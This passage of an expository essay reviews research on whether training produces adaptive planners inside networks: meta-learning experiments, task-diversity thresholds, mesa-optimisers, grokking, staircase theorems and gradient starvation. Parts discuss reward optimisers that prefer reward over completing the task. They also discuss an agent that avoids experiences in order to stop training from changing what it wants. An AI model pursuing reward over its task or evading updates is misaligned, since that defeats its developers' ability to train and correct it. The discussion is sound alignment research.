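The agents could also generalise from a single result. In a task that Wang and colleagues adapted from a classic experiment with monkeys, the agent saw two pictures, one of which brought a reward throughout the episode. The best agents guessed once and then always chose the right picture, even with test pictures they had never seen. But only 43 per cent of training runs with the best settings reached this level, and only 26 per cent with a simpler network. The runs differed in their random starting points, so the same task and training method did not reliably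 produce the ability.

A learned way of learning can also fail when circumstances change. Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of arms whose winning probabilities always added up to one, so a loss on one arm raised the estimated chance of winning on the other. These agents did worse than others when the two arms were independent. They had learned to rely on a pattern in their training tasks, just as an agent might learn to rely on the exit being to the right.

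Some evidence suggests that brains are organised in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment by Hattori and colleagues in which animals had to track which choice was currently rewarded. Their improvement from session to session depended on changing connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while their learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity. This resembles a network whose weights change slowly and whose state changes quickly, though it doesn't show that brains revise their heuristics in general.

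### When it pays not to learn

Training will favour adaptation only if it is worth the time it takes. Suppose an agent spends *T* steps in each environment, which we can call its lifetime, and gets one point for each step on which it makes the right response. A fixed response is right in a share *p* of lifetimes, so it earns *pT* points on average. Alternatively, the agent can spend *k* steps on tests that earn nothing, and then make the right response for the rest of its life. This earns *T* − *k* points. Testing therefore pays when

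$$T-k>pT,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad T>\frac{k}{1-p}$$

If testing takes two steps and the fixed response is right in 90 per cent of lifetimes, the two strategies score the same on average in a lifetime of 20 steps. In a lifetime of 15 steps, the fixed response averages 13.5 points and testing scores 13. In a lifetime of 30 steps, the fixed response averages 27 and testing scores 28. If the fixed response were right in 99 per cent of lifetimes, testing would score higher only in lifetimes longer than 200 steps. So a mechanism for checking a jump rule that almost always works may never be worth having unless levels are long or the same mechanism checks many other rules.

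Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a harder version in which tests give noisy results. Their agent chooses between a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm with an average payout of *μ*. This average stays the same throughout a lifetime but varies between lifetimes around a mean of −1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the risky arm is the better one in only about 2 per cent of lifetimes, but with a standard deviation of 2 it is better in about 31 per cent. An agent that tries the risky arm *n* times and then sticks to the arm that looks better can expect a total of

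$$-n+\mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,P(\hat{\mu}>0)\big]$$

where *μ̂* is its estimate of *μ* after the *n* tries. Each try loses a point on average, hence the −*n*, and the rest is what it expects to earn in its remaining *T* − *n* steps.

The best *n* is zero when the risky arm is hardly ever better, and also when the payouts are so noisy that the agent's life would be nearly over before it could tell which arm to choose. In the second case, adapting would be very valuable if the agent could do it in time, but it can't, so a fixed response is best. We therefore can't infer from varied environments alone that agents will be adaptive.

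Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks under many combinations of variety, noise and lifetime. Some networks learned to explore and others always chose the safe arm, and the boundary between them was roughly where the theory predicted. Close to the boundary, where exploring was still slightly better, the researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting conditions. Some of these explored and the rest never tried the risky arm. Well away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks used a similar strategy, so chance matters most when adaptation brings only a small advantage.

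The same pattern appeared in a maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one was in one of five places, and the largest was in one of eleven. Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Agents trained with one lifetime length did worse when that length changed, so even their decision about whether to explore was partly a fixed response to training conditions.

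### How many tasks it takes

Researchers have also varied the number of training tasks while keeping the type of task the same. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) turned one collection of handwritten digits into thousands of tasks by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels. In each task, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, saw a series of labelled pictures and had to predict the next picture's label.

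With few training tasks, the networks memorised them all and did not improve when given more examples. With more tasks, they could use the examples to identify which training task they had been given, but they couldn't learn a new one. They began to learn new tasks from the examples only with at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough network. After training on digits alone, they could learn to classify pictures of clothing with 62 per cent accuracy after 99 examples, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy on small colour photographs was only 19 per cent.

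A network's success depended less on its number of weights than on how much information it could carry from the examples to its next prediction. This fits Ruthenis's expectation that working memory would limit what an adaptive agent can do. In one case, the error barely fell for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. When Kirsch and colleagues used one particular labelling more often than the others, this plateau disappeared. Memorising something easy first seems to have helped the network learn how to learn.

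*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough that the ideal behaviour can be calculated. Each task is defined by eight hidden numbers. In each example, the output is the sum of eight inputs weighted by these numbers, plus some noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and has to predict the next output.

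There are two good ways to do this. A memoriser compares the examples with every task from training and averages those tasks, weighted by how well each one fits. A generaliser uses ridge regression, a standard statistical formula that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone. The memoriser gets the best possible score on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memoriser. Those trained on more tasks came closer to the generaliser, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made networks below the threshold more like the memoriser, but made those above it more like the generaliser, even though the memoriser would still have scored better in training. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of hidden numbers doubled, a modest increase given how much faster the range of possible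 tasks grows.

Later work supports the general pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorising to generalising in several settings, including drawing balls from urns. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyses the change mathematically in a simplified transformer, and measures task diversity by the number of tasks relative to the number of dimensions in each task.

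The evidence is mixed on whether these thresholds support Ruthenis's argument that agents derive rules when they run out of memory. When Raventós and colleagues gave a small network more layers, its threshold went up, as if it could now memorise more tasks. But widening their larger network did not change its threshold. A rough count also suggests that the larger network had spare capacity, since 32,768 tasks with eight numbers each come to about 262,000 numbers, while a network of that shape has around 1.6 million weights.

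Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, offer a different explanation. They studied a small transformer and concluded that the threshold depends on how quickly its memorising and generalising parts learn, not on limited capacity. With many tasks, memorising takes longer, so the network learns the general solution first.

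If they are right, the argument from need is too cautious in one way, because a network may learn to derive its responses long before its memory is full. But the argument is also less secure. If a network generalises only because memorising is slow, it may stop generalising once memorising has caught up.

### Adaptation that appears and then fades

This happened in some of the experiments by Raventós and colleagues. In their smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Networks trained on fewer tasks first moved closer to the generaliser, then drifted back towards the memoriser. The time before adaptation began to fade grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Above the threshold, adaptation did not fade even after two million training steps.

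*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) summarises *The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) as showing that in-context learning can emerge early in training and later give way to knowledge stored in the weights. It also cites *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* (Singh et al., 2025), which relates this fading to how quickly a network acquires each strategy. Ku and colleagues suggest that the stored solution may even reuse parts of the network that first developed for in-context learning.

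Their own experiments tested how predictable the environment has to be before a network stops adapting. In the main task, the network had to label a handwritten character as 0 or 1. The input included two labelled examples, one of which showed the same character. The network could copy that label or use the one it had memorised for the character. The researchers varied how often the examples were correct and how often the true labels changed from one training batch to the next. They did the same with a task that involved predicting points on a wave, and trained 819 networks in all.

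To find out which source a network relied on, they gave it examples from a completely new set of labels and measured its error against both the new labels and the current training labels. The score was

$$S=\frac{E_{\text{stored}}}{E_{\text{context}}+E_{\text{stored}}}$$

where *E*<sub>context</sub> is the error against the new labels in the input and *E*<sub>stored</sub> is the error against the training labels. A score above one half means the network mainly followed the examples.

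In the character task, networks relied on the examples across a wide range of conditions, as long as the examples were usually correct, even when each label had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of changing between batches. When the labels never changed, most networks relied on what they had memorised. In the wave task, the shift to memorisation was more gradual, but it also steepened as the environment approached complete stability.

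The break-even calculation helps to explain one exception. When the examples were always correct, networks could keep relying on them even though the labels never changed. These networks lost no points by reading the examples, so *k* was effectively zero and memorising brought no advantage. Their choice of strategy then depended mostly on which was easier to learn. Ku and colleagues tested this by changing the number of characters. With 1,623 characters to memorise, networks typically followed the examples first and shifted to memorised labels later. With only 100, they started with memorised labels and gradually came to rely more on the examples.

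Fading therefore isn't a general law, but it is evidence against any simple version of the takeover claim. In Ruthenis's account, the adaptive part of the agent becomes more useful as it leads the agent into new situations. In these experiments the situations repeat, so training has time to make fixed responses as useful as planning. A planner could keep its advantage only if the agent kept meeting new situations faster than training could make them familiar. That may well be true of an agent in the open world, but probably not of one that replays the same few thousand levels.

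### How far up the stages the experiments go

Most of this adaptation belongs to the earliest stage. Raventós and colleagues' networks learned to apply one formula to eight unknown numbers, which is more complicated than measuring a jump but is the same kind of adaptation. Wang and colleagues' agent always pulled the same arm to find out which other arm to choose. These agents could handle values they had never seen, but only for a type of change that training had covered thoroughly.

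Agents can also revise rules by trial, at least on a small scale. Duan and colleagues' agents had to discover by acting how a new environment worked. About 140 separate quantities determined what would happen, too many for a table of stored procedures to cover every combination. Kirsch and colleagues' networks also went beyond their training when they learned to classify clothing, although they received labelled examples and did not choose any experiments. In all these cases, the agent lacked the same kind of information in every environment. None of the researchers tested the equivalent of a button that suddenly does something no button had done before.

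The evidence for revising rules in imagination is weaker. In another task by Wang and colleagues, one action led to room A 75 per cent of the time and otherwise to room B, and the other action did the reverse. Suppose the agent chose the first action, landed in room B, the less likely result, and won. An agent that only repeated successful actions would choose the first action again, but one that understood the layout would switch to the second. The trained agent switched, although its training algorithm strengthened successful actions and used no model of the environment. This looks like reasoning from a model, but because the layout never changed, training could also have taught the agent a fixed rule such as "after winning in room B, choose the second action". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

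None of these experiments tested abstraction or a complete set of concepts, and none involved searching for a planner inside an agent. Researchers have since searched for planners inside networks trained to play games.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether an adaptive mechanism can overrule an established heuristic. Most of the agents had learned to adapt from the beginning, so they had no equivalent of a jump rule that had already succeeded thousands of times. The experiments by Ku and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they gave networks new evidence that conflicted with memorised labels. When training had been perfectly stable, most networks still gave the memorised labels, even though the examples in the input contained the right answer.

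## Whether gradient descent would build a meta-level mechanism

In Wang and colleagues' picture-choosing task, learning from a single result earned the most points, but in more than half of the training runs the networks never learned to do this. A useful mechanism can fail to appear for two reasons. Training may favour another solution that scores just as well, such as a bigger set of fixed rules. Or the mechanism may be the better solution, but no series of small improvements leads to it. Most of the forum debate is about the first possibility, although researchers have more rigorous results on the second.

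### Short programs and fast programs

The usual reason to expect a network to search for its answers is that a search procedure is compact. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimiser", describes such a system as a compressed version of whatever behaviour it produces. Suppose the route through a maze has 1,000 two-way junctions. Storing the route takes 1,000 bits, and a route ten times as long takes ten times as many, while a procedure for searching mazes stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even after training on only one.

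John Wentworth gives a reason why training would favour meta-level mechanisms. Training is more likely to find a solution that fixes fewer weights, because more settings of the remaining weights implement it. In a network with 100 on-off switches in place of weights, a solution that fixes 20 switches leaves 2⁸⁰ settings of the others, and one that fixes 60 leaves 2⁴⁰, so a random setting is about a trillion times more likely to implement the first.

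Hubinger and colleagues also model how the balance between stored rules and search depends on variety. Training can apply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Building a search that contributes *x* bits in every environment costs *f*(*x*) of these. The rest goes into tuning rules for *N* environments, each of which needs a completely different policy. The total in each environment is then

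$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

An extra bit of search is therefore worth building as long as it uses fewer than *N* bits of the budget. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 environments, the best split gets 5 bits from search and 997.5 from tuned rules. With 100 environments, it gets 50 bits from search and 75 from rules. With 1,000, the whole budget goes into search, which contributes 100 bits.

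Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes many questionable assumptions. One is that the environments have nothing in common. Rules that work in many environments would greatly reduce the tuning needed, as they would in the count of one rule per game level. The model also assumes that training can always find the search by using *f*(*x*) of optimization power, but gradient descent may be unable to reach it.

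Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replied that compactness is the wrong measure because it ignores running time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, but a network has to produce its answer within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation or memory it uses for search is unavailable for running a better policy directly.

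A budget of 50 steps is tight in the long maze. A search that explored every branch at once, one junction per step, would have covered only a twentieth of the route before the steps ran out. Looking up a stored turn, by contrast, takes very few steps.

Hubinger and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage internal search, and they noted that developers at the time used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours finely tuned heuristics. Vendrov argues that a fixed budget has much the same effect, even without an explicit penalty.

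Some networks can take more serial steps than others. A recurrent network can keep working on a problem from one step to the next. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, like those De Sabbata and colleagues trained, also gets far more serial steps than one pass through its layers allows. The objection is weaker for these systems, though search still takes them time.

Vendrov makes an exception for randomised mazes. They offer few shortcuts for heuristics to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and a bias towards simplicity could lead gradient descent to favour search. His argument also applies only to search, which he defines as evaluating many candidates before returning the best. He allows that gradient descent might favour control, and even hierarchical control. A thermostat, for example, controls temperature by comparing it with a target and acting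 on the difference.

This second exception is important for meta-level mechanisms because some need very little computation. A gate that weakens the jump rule after a vase breaks, for example, is more like a thermostat than a maze search. So the computation required makes gradient descent less likely to build a heuristic generator that has to search for new rules, but hardly affects whether it would build a mechanism that only selects or suppresses rules the agent already has.

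### Recursion and reusable heuristics

Wentworth replied that Vendrov's picture of search was too crude. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle breaks the problem up, perhaps by finding a way to Sacramento first, instead of listing complete routes and comparing them. The same procedure can solve the whole problem and its parts if it accepts any starting point and destination. A search that can take on new goals can therefore call itself on its subproblems, so the network has to store only one procedure.

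Searches with different goals can also share many of the heuristics that problem relaxation produces. Storing solutions to recurring subproblems saves further time. Together, these savings might keep a general-purpose search within a computational budget that brute force would exceed many times over.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly because they mean different things by "search". Vendrov counts gradient descent and the path-finding algorithm A* as search because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, but he does not count a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on abstractions and analogies. Wentworth considers that person a good example of general-purpose search. Vendrov could therefore be right that networks won't evaluate millions of candidates, and Wentworth could also be right that they will solve new problems by breaking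 them up.

Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect trained networks to contain something like A*, despite the extra computation, and said he had changed his mind substantially. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a routine that develops in the tenth layer isn't available in the twentieth unless training builds it again there. A network that needs a new copy for each level of recursion loses much of the saving from reusing the routine. Vendrov still rejected the claim that gradient descent selects for compactness.

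### What grokking can tell us about simplicity

Researchers can partly test that last claim. Many developers train networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. This amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights. Vendrov thinks this pressure towards small weights is why large networks generalise, and that it differs from a pressure towards short programs.

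Suppose 100 cues all indicate an incoming missile, each with a value of 1, and the agent jumps when their weighted total reaches 10. If the agent relies on a single cue, that cue needs a weight of 10, whose square is 100. If it relies on all 100 cues, each needs a weight of 0.1, and the squares add up to 1. Weight decay therefore strongly favours using all the cues, which looks more like a bundle of heuristics than a compact rule.

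The best-known evidence comes from *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later. Neel Nanda analysed a small transformer that had grokked modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training set. It then gradually developed a general method, which treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, and weight decay removed the memorised answers. Vendrov cites this work as an example of weight decay slowly selecting a general algorithm over memorisation.

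This might happen because each memorised sum needs some weight of its own, so the penalty for memorising grows with the number of examples, while the penalty for the rotation method stays the same. If each memorised sum added 1 unit to the penalty and the rotation method added 500 (both figures are invented), the rotation method would have the lower penalty for any training set of more than 500 sums.

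So training can favour a general procedure over a table of answers even after the table has stopped making mistakes on the training data. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' argument, but it is much weaker evidence that training would favour search. The rotation method is a fixed formula that tests no candidate answers, and the network can run it in the same layers it used for memorising. The general solution was also compact and fast and had small weights, so grokking doesn't show which of these properties made the difference. A better test would check whether training favours a short, slow program or a long, fast one when both have equal training scores.

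Another participant in the forum discussion suspected that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. His then-unfinished mathematics indicated that when a network computes fewer independent features, more changes to its weights leave its output almost the same, which makes the network easier for training to find. Vendrov objected that if large models were really simple programs, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. He said they managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. The other participant replied that a model's weights could have a great deal of freedom to change even if no individual weight could be removed. Neither had a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

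### Three parts that work only together

Even if training favoured a meta-level mechanism, gradient descent would still have to be able to reach it. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, performance must improve more or less steadily along the way. They suspect that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before the algorithm brings any benefit.

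The following example is only an illustration. Suppose that a minimal mechanism for dealing with the jump rule has three parts, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Part *a* detects that the level has changed, part *b* holds an alternative rule, and part *c* switches to it. Early in training, each has a strength of 0.1. If the parts pay off only together, the gain in score is their product, and the slope in *a*, which determines how strongly gradient descent increases *a*, is

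$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(abc)=bc=0.01$$

If partial versions also pay, the gain might be *a* + *ab* + *abc*, and the slope is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(a+ab+abc)=1+b+bc=1.11$$

The second slope is 111 times as steep, although the complete mechanism is the best solution in both cases.

The first slope is still positive, so gradient descent makes progress, but slowly, and much more slowly if the parts start out weaker. If each part grows at a rate equal to its slope until it reaches 1, a mechanism that helps only when complete takes 9 units of time to form from a starting strength of 0.1 and 99 units from 0.01. When partial versions also help, it takes less than 3 units from either starting point, because *a* grows first, which steepens the slope for *b*, and then both steepen the slope for *c*.

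Weight decay can prevent the mechanism from forming in the first case. If it shrinks each part by more than a tenth of its strength per unit of time, a part at strength 0.1 loses more than the 0.01 it gains, and the parts shrink towards zero. Weight decay would then remove the unfinished mechanism, as it removed memorised sums in the grokking experiments.

Some partial versions of a meta-level mechanism would be useful. An agent that only detects a change could slow down when a level looks odd. If it also has an alternative rule, it will sometimes use the better of the two. Switching reliably to the better rule would then add the rest of the benefit. Thane Ruthenis's six stages from reflexes to planning imply that there are useful steps like these at every stage, and this is probably the claim in his account that most needs testing.

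### Staircases and leaps

Mathematicians have proved something close to this for simple networks. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, consider inputs made of *d* values, each of them +1 or −1 at random. The correct output depends on only a few of these values, and the network has to find out which. Two of their examples are

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$$

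Both depend on the same three inputs, and a method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features needs at least on the order of *d*³ examples to learn either. A network trained by gradient descent learns *h*₂ much more easily than *h*₁. The first term of *h*₂ depends on *z*₁ alone, so the network can learn the dependence on *z*₁ first, then pick up *z*₂ through its product with *z*₁, and then *z*₃. The function *h*₁ has no such starting point, because when the inputs are random, knowing *z*₁ and *z*₂ doesn't help predict whether the product of all three will be +1 or −1.

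A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. For example, *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + *z*₄ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ has the property, because all four inputs appear separately before the last term combines them. But *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₃*z*₄ lacks it, because *z*₃*z*₄ adds two new inputs wherever it comes in the order.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a function must have this property to be learned from a number of examples proportional to *d*, and that having it is enough except in some rare symmetrical cases. Their proof compares training with an idealised process in which the weights on the relevant inputs start at zero. For functions without the property, the error in that process never gets close to zero. This matches the worked example with *a*, *b* and *c* all starting at 0, where the slope of *abc* is exactly zero in every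 direction.

A function that lacks the property may still be learnable with more data. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how much more by the function's *leap*, which is the largest number of new inputs that any term brings in at once when the terms are in the best order. They conjecture that, leaving aside logarithmic factors, the training time grows as

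$$d^{\max(\text{Leap},\,2)}$$

With 1,000 inputs, a staircase with a leap of one would take roughly a million steps to learn, the product of three inputs would take a billion, and a product of five inputs would take a million billion. They proved a version of this for one class of functions and for two-layer networks, under additional assumptions about training. They also showed that the network learns the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from one nearly flat region to the next. The long plateau in Kirsch and colleagues' training may have been such a region, though nobody has shown that it had the same cause.

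We should be careful in applying these theorems to agents because they are about which inputs a function depends on, whereas a meta-level mechanism consists of parts that act on the agent's own rules. A network with many layers also learns in ways that a two-layer network can't. The theorems make the worked example more credible, but we can't use them to work out how big a leap a heuristic generator would be.

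The random inputs also make the problem unusually hard. If each input were +1 in 75 per cent of cases instead of 50, the product of three inputs would be +1 in 62.5 per cent of the cases where *z*₁ is +1, and in 37.5 per cent of the cases where *z*₁ is −1. The network could then learn something about the product from a single input. Game levels and written text are full of such correlations, so real training probably provides more partial information to learn from than the theorems assume.

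### Digital organisms that learned to compare

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested the same idea in an evolution experiment, with something much more complicated than a product of three inputs. They studied small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for the energy to run. The first program could only copy itself. Programs received extra energy for performing any of nine logical functions on 32-bit strings.

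The hardest function, called EQU, compares two strings and marks the positions where they agree. The only logical operation available to the programs was "not both", and EQU requires at least five uses of it. The researchers gave larger rewards for harder functions. The two easiest doubled a program's energy, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46 per cent). They then removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in each of the 36 possible ways, and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34 per cent), and at least once under every set of rewards, so it didn't depend on a reward for any particular simpler function. But Lenski and colleagues conclude that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones provided that selection also favoured the simpler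 ones, which is what the staircase theorems would lead us to expect.

They also traced one successful population step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. It depended on 35 of those instructions, and removing any one of them destroyed it. All but one of the 35 were in place before the program could perform EQU, and 22 also served simpler functions. A complex ability with dozens of interdependent parts can therefore appear in a single small step, once earlier steps have produced the other parts for different reasons.

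Of the 111 changes, 45 improved the program, 48 made no difference and 18 made it worse. The change just before EQU appeared disabled one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, the program could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a harmful change one step earlier.

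That weakens the comparison with gradient descent. A population can carry a harmful mutation for a generation or two, whereas gradient descent follows the local slope and departs from it only because of noise from its random batches of examples. But gradient descent adjusts every weight in a useful direction at once, while mutation changes programs at random. Gradient descent could therefore be better than evolution at building a mechanism when each step improves performance, and worse when the mechanism requires intermediate steps that don't.

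The researchers also designed a series of rewards for intermediate steps. Nobody does this for meta-level mechanisms, but an agent that plays varied levels may still be rewarded for intermediate steps, since trying out the buttons and adjusting to a new jump height both earn points.

### How early rules can starve later ones

Earlier skills helped Lenski and colleagues' programs, but they can also hinder the learning of new ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for one way this happens. If one feature appears in all the examples of a class and another in only some, the common feature takes most of the gradient and the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

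In the usual training of classifiers, each example changes the network's output in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. When an easily learned feature raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example provides a training signal 50 times weaker for learning its other useful features.

Pezeshki, Lajoie and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal treatment. In their simplest example, a network has to separate two groups of points. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal position alone was just enough to tell the groups apart, the network stopped using the vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different version of gradient descent did not bring it back. Their theorem is

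$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2}<0$$

where *s*₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and *z*₂* is how much the fully trained network responds to the weaker one. Making the strong feature stronger weakens the final response to the other. The theorem covers a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights, with two classes and two features whose effects overlap.

The researchers then looked for the effect in ordinary networks. One task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training pictures but in only 10 per cent of the test pictures. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape alone could give a score of at most 75 per cent. A normally trained network scored 23.7 per cent on the test, far worse than guessing, because it relied on colour. A network trained on grey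 pictures scored 73.0 per cent.

Pezeshki and colleagues raised the first figure to 68.4 per cent with a penalty on large outputs, which kept the network from becoming too confident. When they showed this network colour without any digit, it did as badly as the normal one. Like the normal network, it had learned to use colour, but it had then learned shape too. They chose the penalty's settings using the test pictures, so the result is better evidence that such control is possible than of how well it would work in practice.

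Ruthenis uses gradient starvation in an argument that gradient descent is greedy. Training often rewards a quantity that depends on an abstract concept, which the network can't represent until it has learned many simpler ones. Gradient descent takes the locally steepest path, so it attaches heuristics to whatever proxies the network can already represent. A patient designer would instead build the network's picture of the world first, then attach the right behaviour to the right concept. In a platform game, for example, the agent can learn to move right long before it has any concept of finishing a level. By the time it has that concept, moving right works so well that new heuristics based on the concept would improve performance very little.

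*Gradient Starvation* supports the core of this argument. It shows that learning a feature that gets the training examples right can stop a network from learning another that would work better on other examples. Pezeshki and colleagues repeat a thought experiment about a network that learns chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

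But their results are about features in classifiers. They did not study agents whose heuristics compete with a planner, and Ruthenis extended the results to that case himself. Something similar should happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent that already chooses the right action almost every time has little left to learn from those choices. No one knows how strong the effect would be on something as complicated as a meta-level mechanism.

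Starvation also depends on the early rules succeeding. Suppose the agent meets 99 ordinary projectiles and one beside a vase, and gives the right response a probability of 0.99 for each ordinary projectile but 0.01 for the one beside the vase. By the formula for classifiers, the 99 ordinary projectiles together exert a pull of 0.99, the same as the single projectile beside the vase. The better the jump rule gets at ordinary cases, the larger the share of the remaining gradient that comes from its failures. Early heuristics would therefore starve a meta-level mechanism in monotonous levels, but much less in levels where they often fail.

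Grokking is another exception. Memorising the sums had left almost no errors for the gradient to correct, but a general method still replaced memorisation because weight decay kept favouring the solution with smaller weights. Weight decay didn't have this effect in Pezeshki and colleagues' example with the points, so it can't be relied on to make a network learn a starved feature.

The digital organisms did better than the classifiers because performing EQU earned them energy that no simpler function could. With the coloured digits, using shape earned mostly the same points as using colour, and the classifiers learned colour first. An agent's existing rules should therefore help a meta-level mechanism develop if the mechanism can earn reward that the rules can't, and hinder it if the rules already earn most of the available reward. The rules may also affect what a planner does once it has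 developed.

### The dispute over greedy training

Whether greedy training misses better policies also came up in the comments on Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner doubts that reinforcement learning will tend to produce *reward optimisers*, agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent needn't contain a search or a meta-level mechanism, but the arguments about whether training would find it apply to those as well.

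Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that gradient descent doesn't find optimal policies, but he could not see why it would miss this one in particular. If a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than just trying to do the task, so he would expect gradient descent to select that policy over time. He thought that if one model has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to find it. He also thought Turner's reasoning might prove too much. If training could only refine what a network already does, it would be surprising that GPT-3 came to use the meanings of words in addition to the statistical associations between them.

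Turner replied that GPT-3 was a different case because its training supplies the correct output every time. In reinforcement learning, the updates depend on what the agent did and what it was representing at the time. Suppose an agent gets a reward for turning right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. It has to tell exits from walls, so training will build features for both. It can make the same turns without representing the counter that records its reward, so the same argument gives no reason to expect a feature for the counter.

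His main point was about exploration. Imagine an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth 1 point, and could enter a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it never enters the maze, no update will ever strengthen blueberry-seeking. A sufficiently reflective agent might stay away on purpose, as people avoid addictive drugs, because it can tell that the blueberry would change what it wants. One commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, since an agent that could predict the update could also predict the 100 points and would go after them. The commenter added that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would do this.

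Christiano did not think that exploration was enough to support the argument. He argued that reward and task completion nearly always differ a little, even in ordinary training, so an agent that attended to reward would gain a small advantage without visiting unusual places. Turner later added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendency to take each action without using a model of the environment.

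The worked example suggests that each of them is right about a different kind of case. Christiano's inference from a lower loss holds where partial versions already reduce the loss. Word meanings are probably like this, because a network that has learned only that "cat" and "dog" occur in similar sentences already predicts text slightly better, and each refinement helps a little more. Where the parts help only together, the complete version would still lower the loss, but the gradient towards it may be too small to have much effect on training.

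Turner's point about exploration adds a case in which there is no gradient toward a meta-level mechanism. If the agent learns early to avoid rooms with vases, it will never lose points for shooting one. Those rooms will then contribute nothing to its training, even if an agent that could revise its jump rule would have won many points in them.

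## How a planner and older heuristics influence each other

Suppose training has given an agent a planner, but the agent still has the jump rule and many other older heuristics. In the forum post *Value Formation*, Ruthenis asks what such an agent's planner would end up working towards. The agent's heuristics already earn at least half of the available reward. Each problem given to the planner lists features of the world and the values those features should take. At first, nothing determines which problems the planner receives.

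### Why training might connect the planner to the heuristics

Ruthenis doubts that greedy training would give the planner the obvious problem to solve, the outer objective. One reason is that the agent's model may contain no concept of that objective, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes.

The other reason, which applies even if the agent has the concept, is that its heuristics can contain knowledge its model lacks. The jump rule produces well-timed leaps, but the model may contain no fact such as "the best moment to leap is when the missile is two steps away". The planner can use only what is in the model, so an agent that left every decision to its planner would lose the timing. If, to use invented figures, the heuristics score 50 points per level and the planner alone scores 30, greedy optimisation will reject the switch to the planner, even if the planner would eventually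 have learned enough to score 90.

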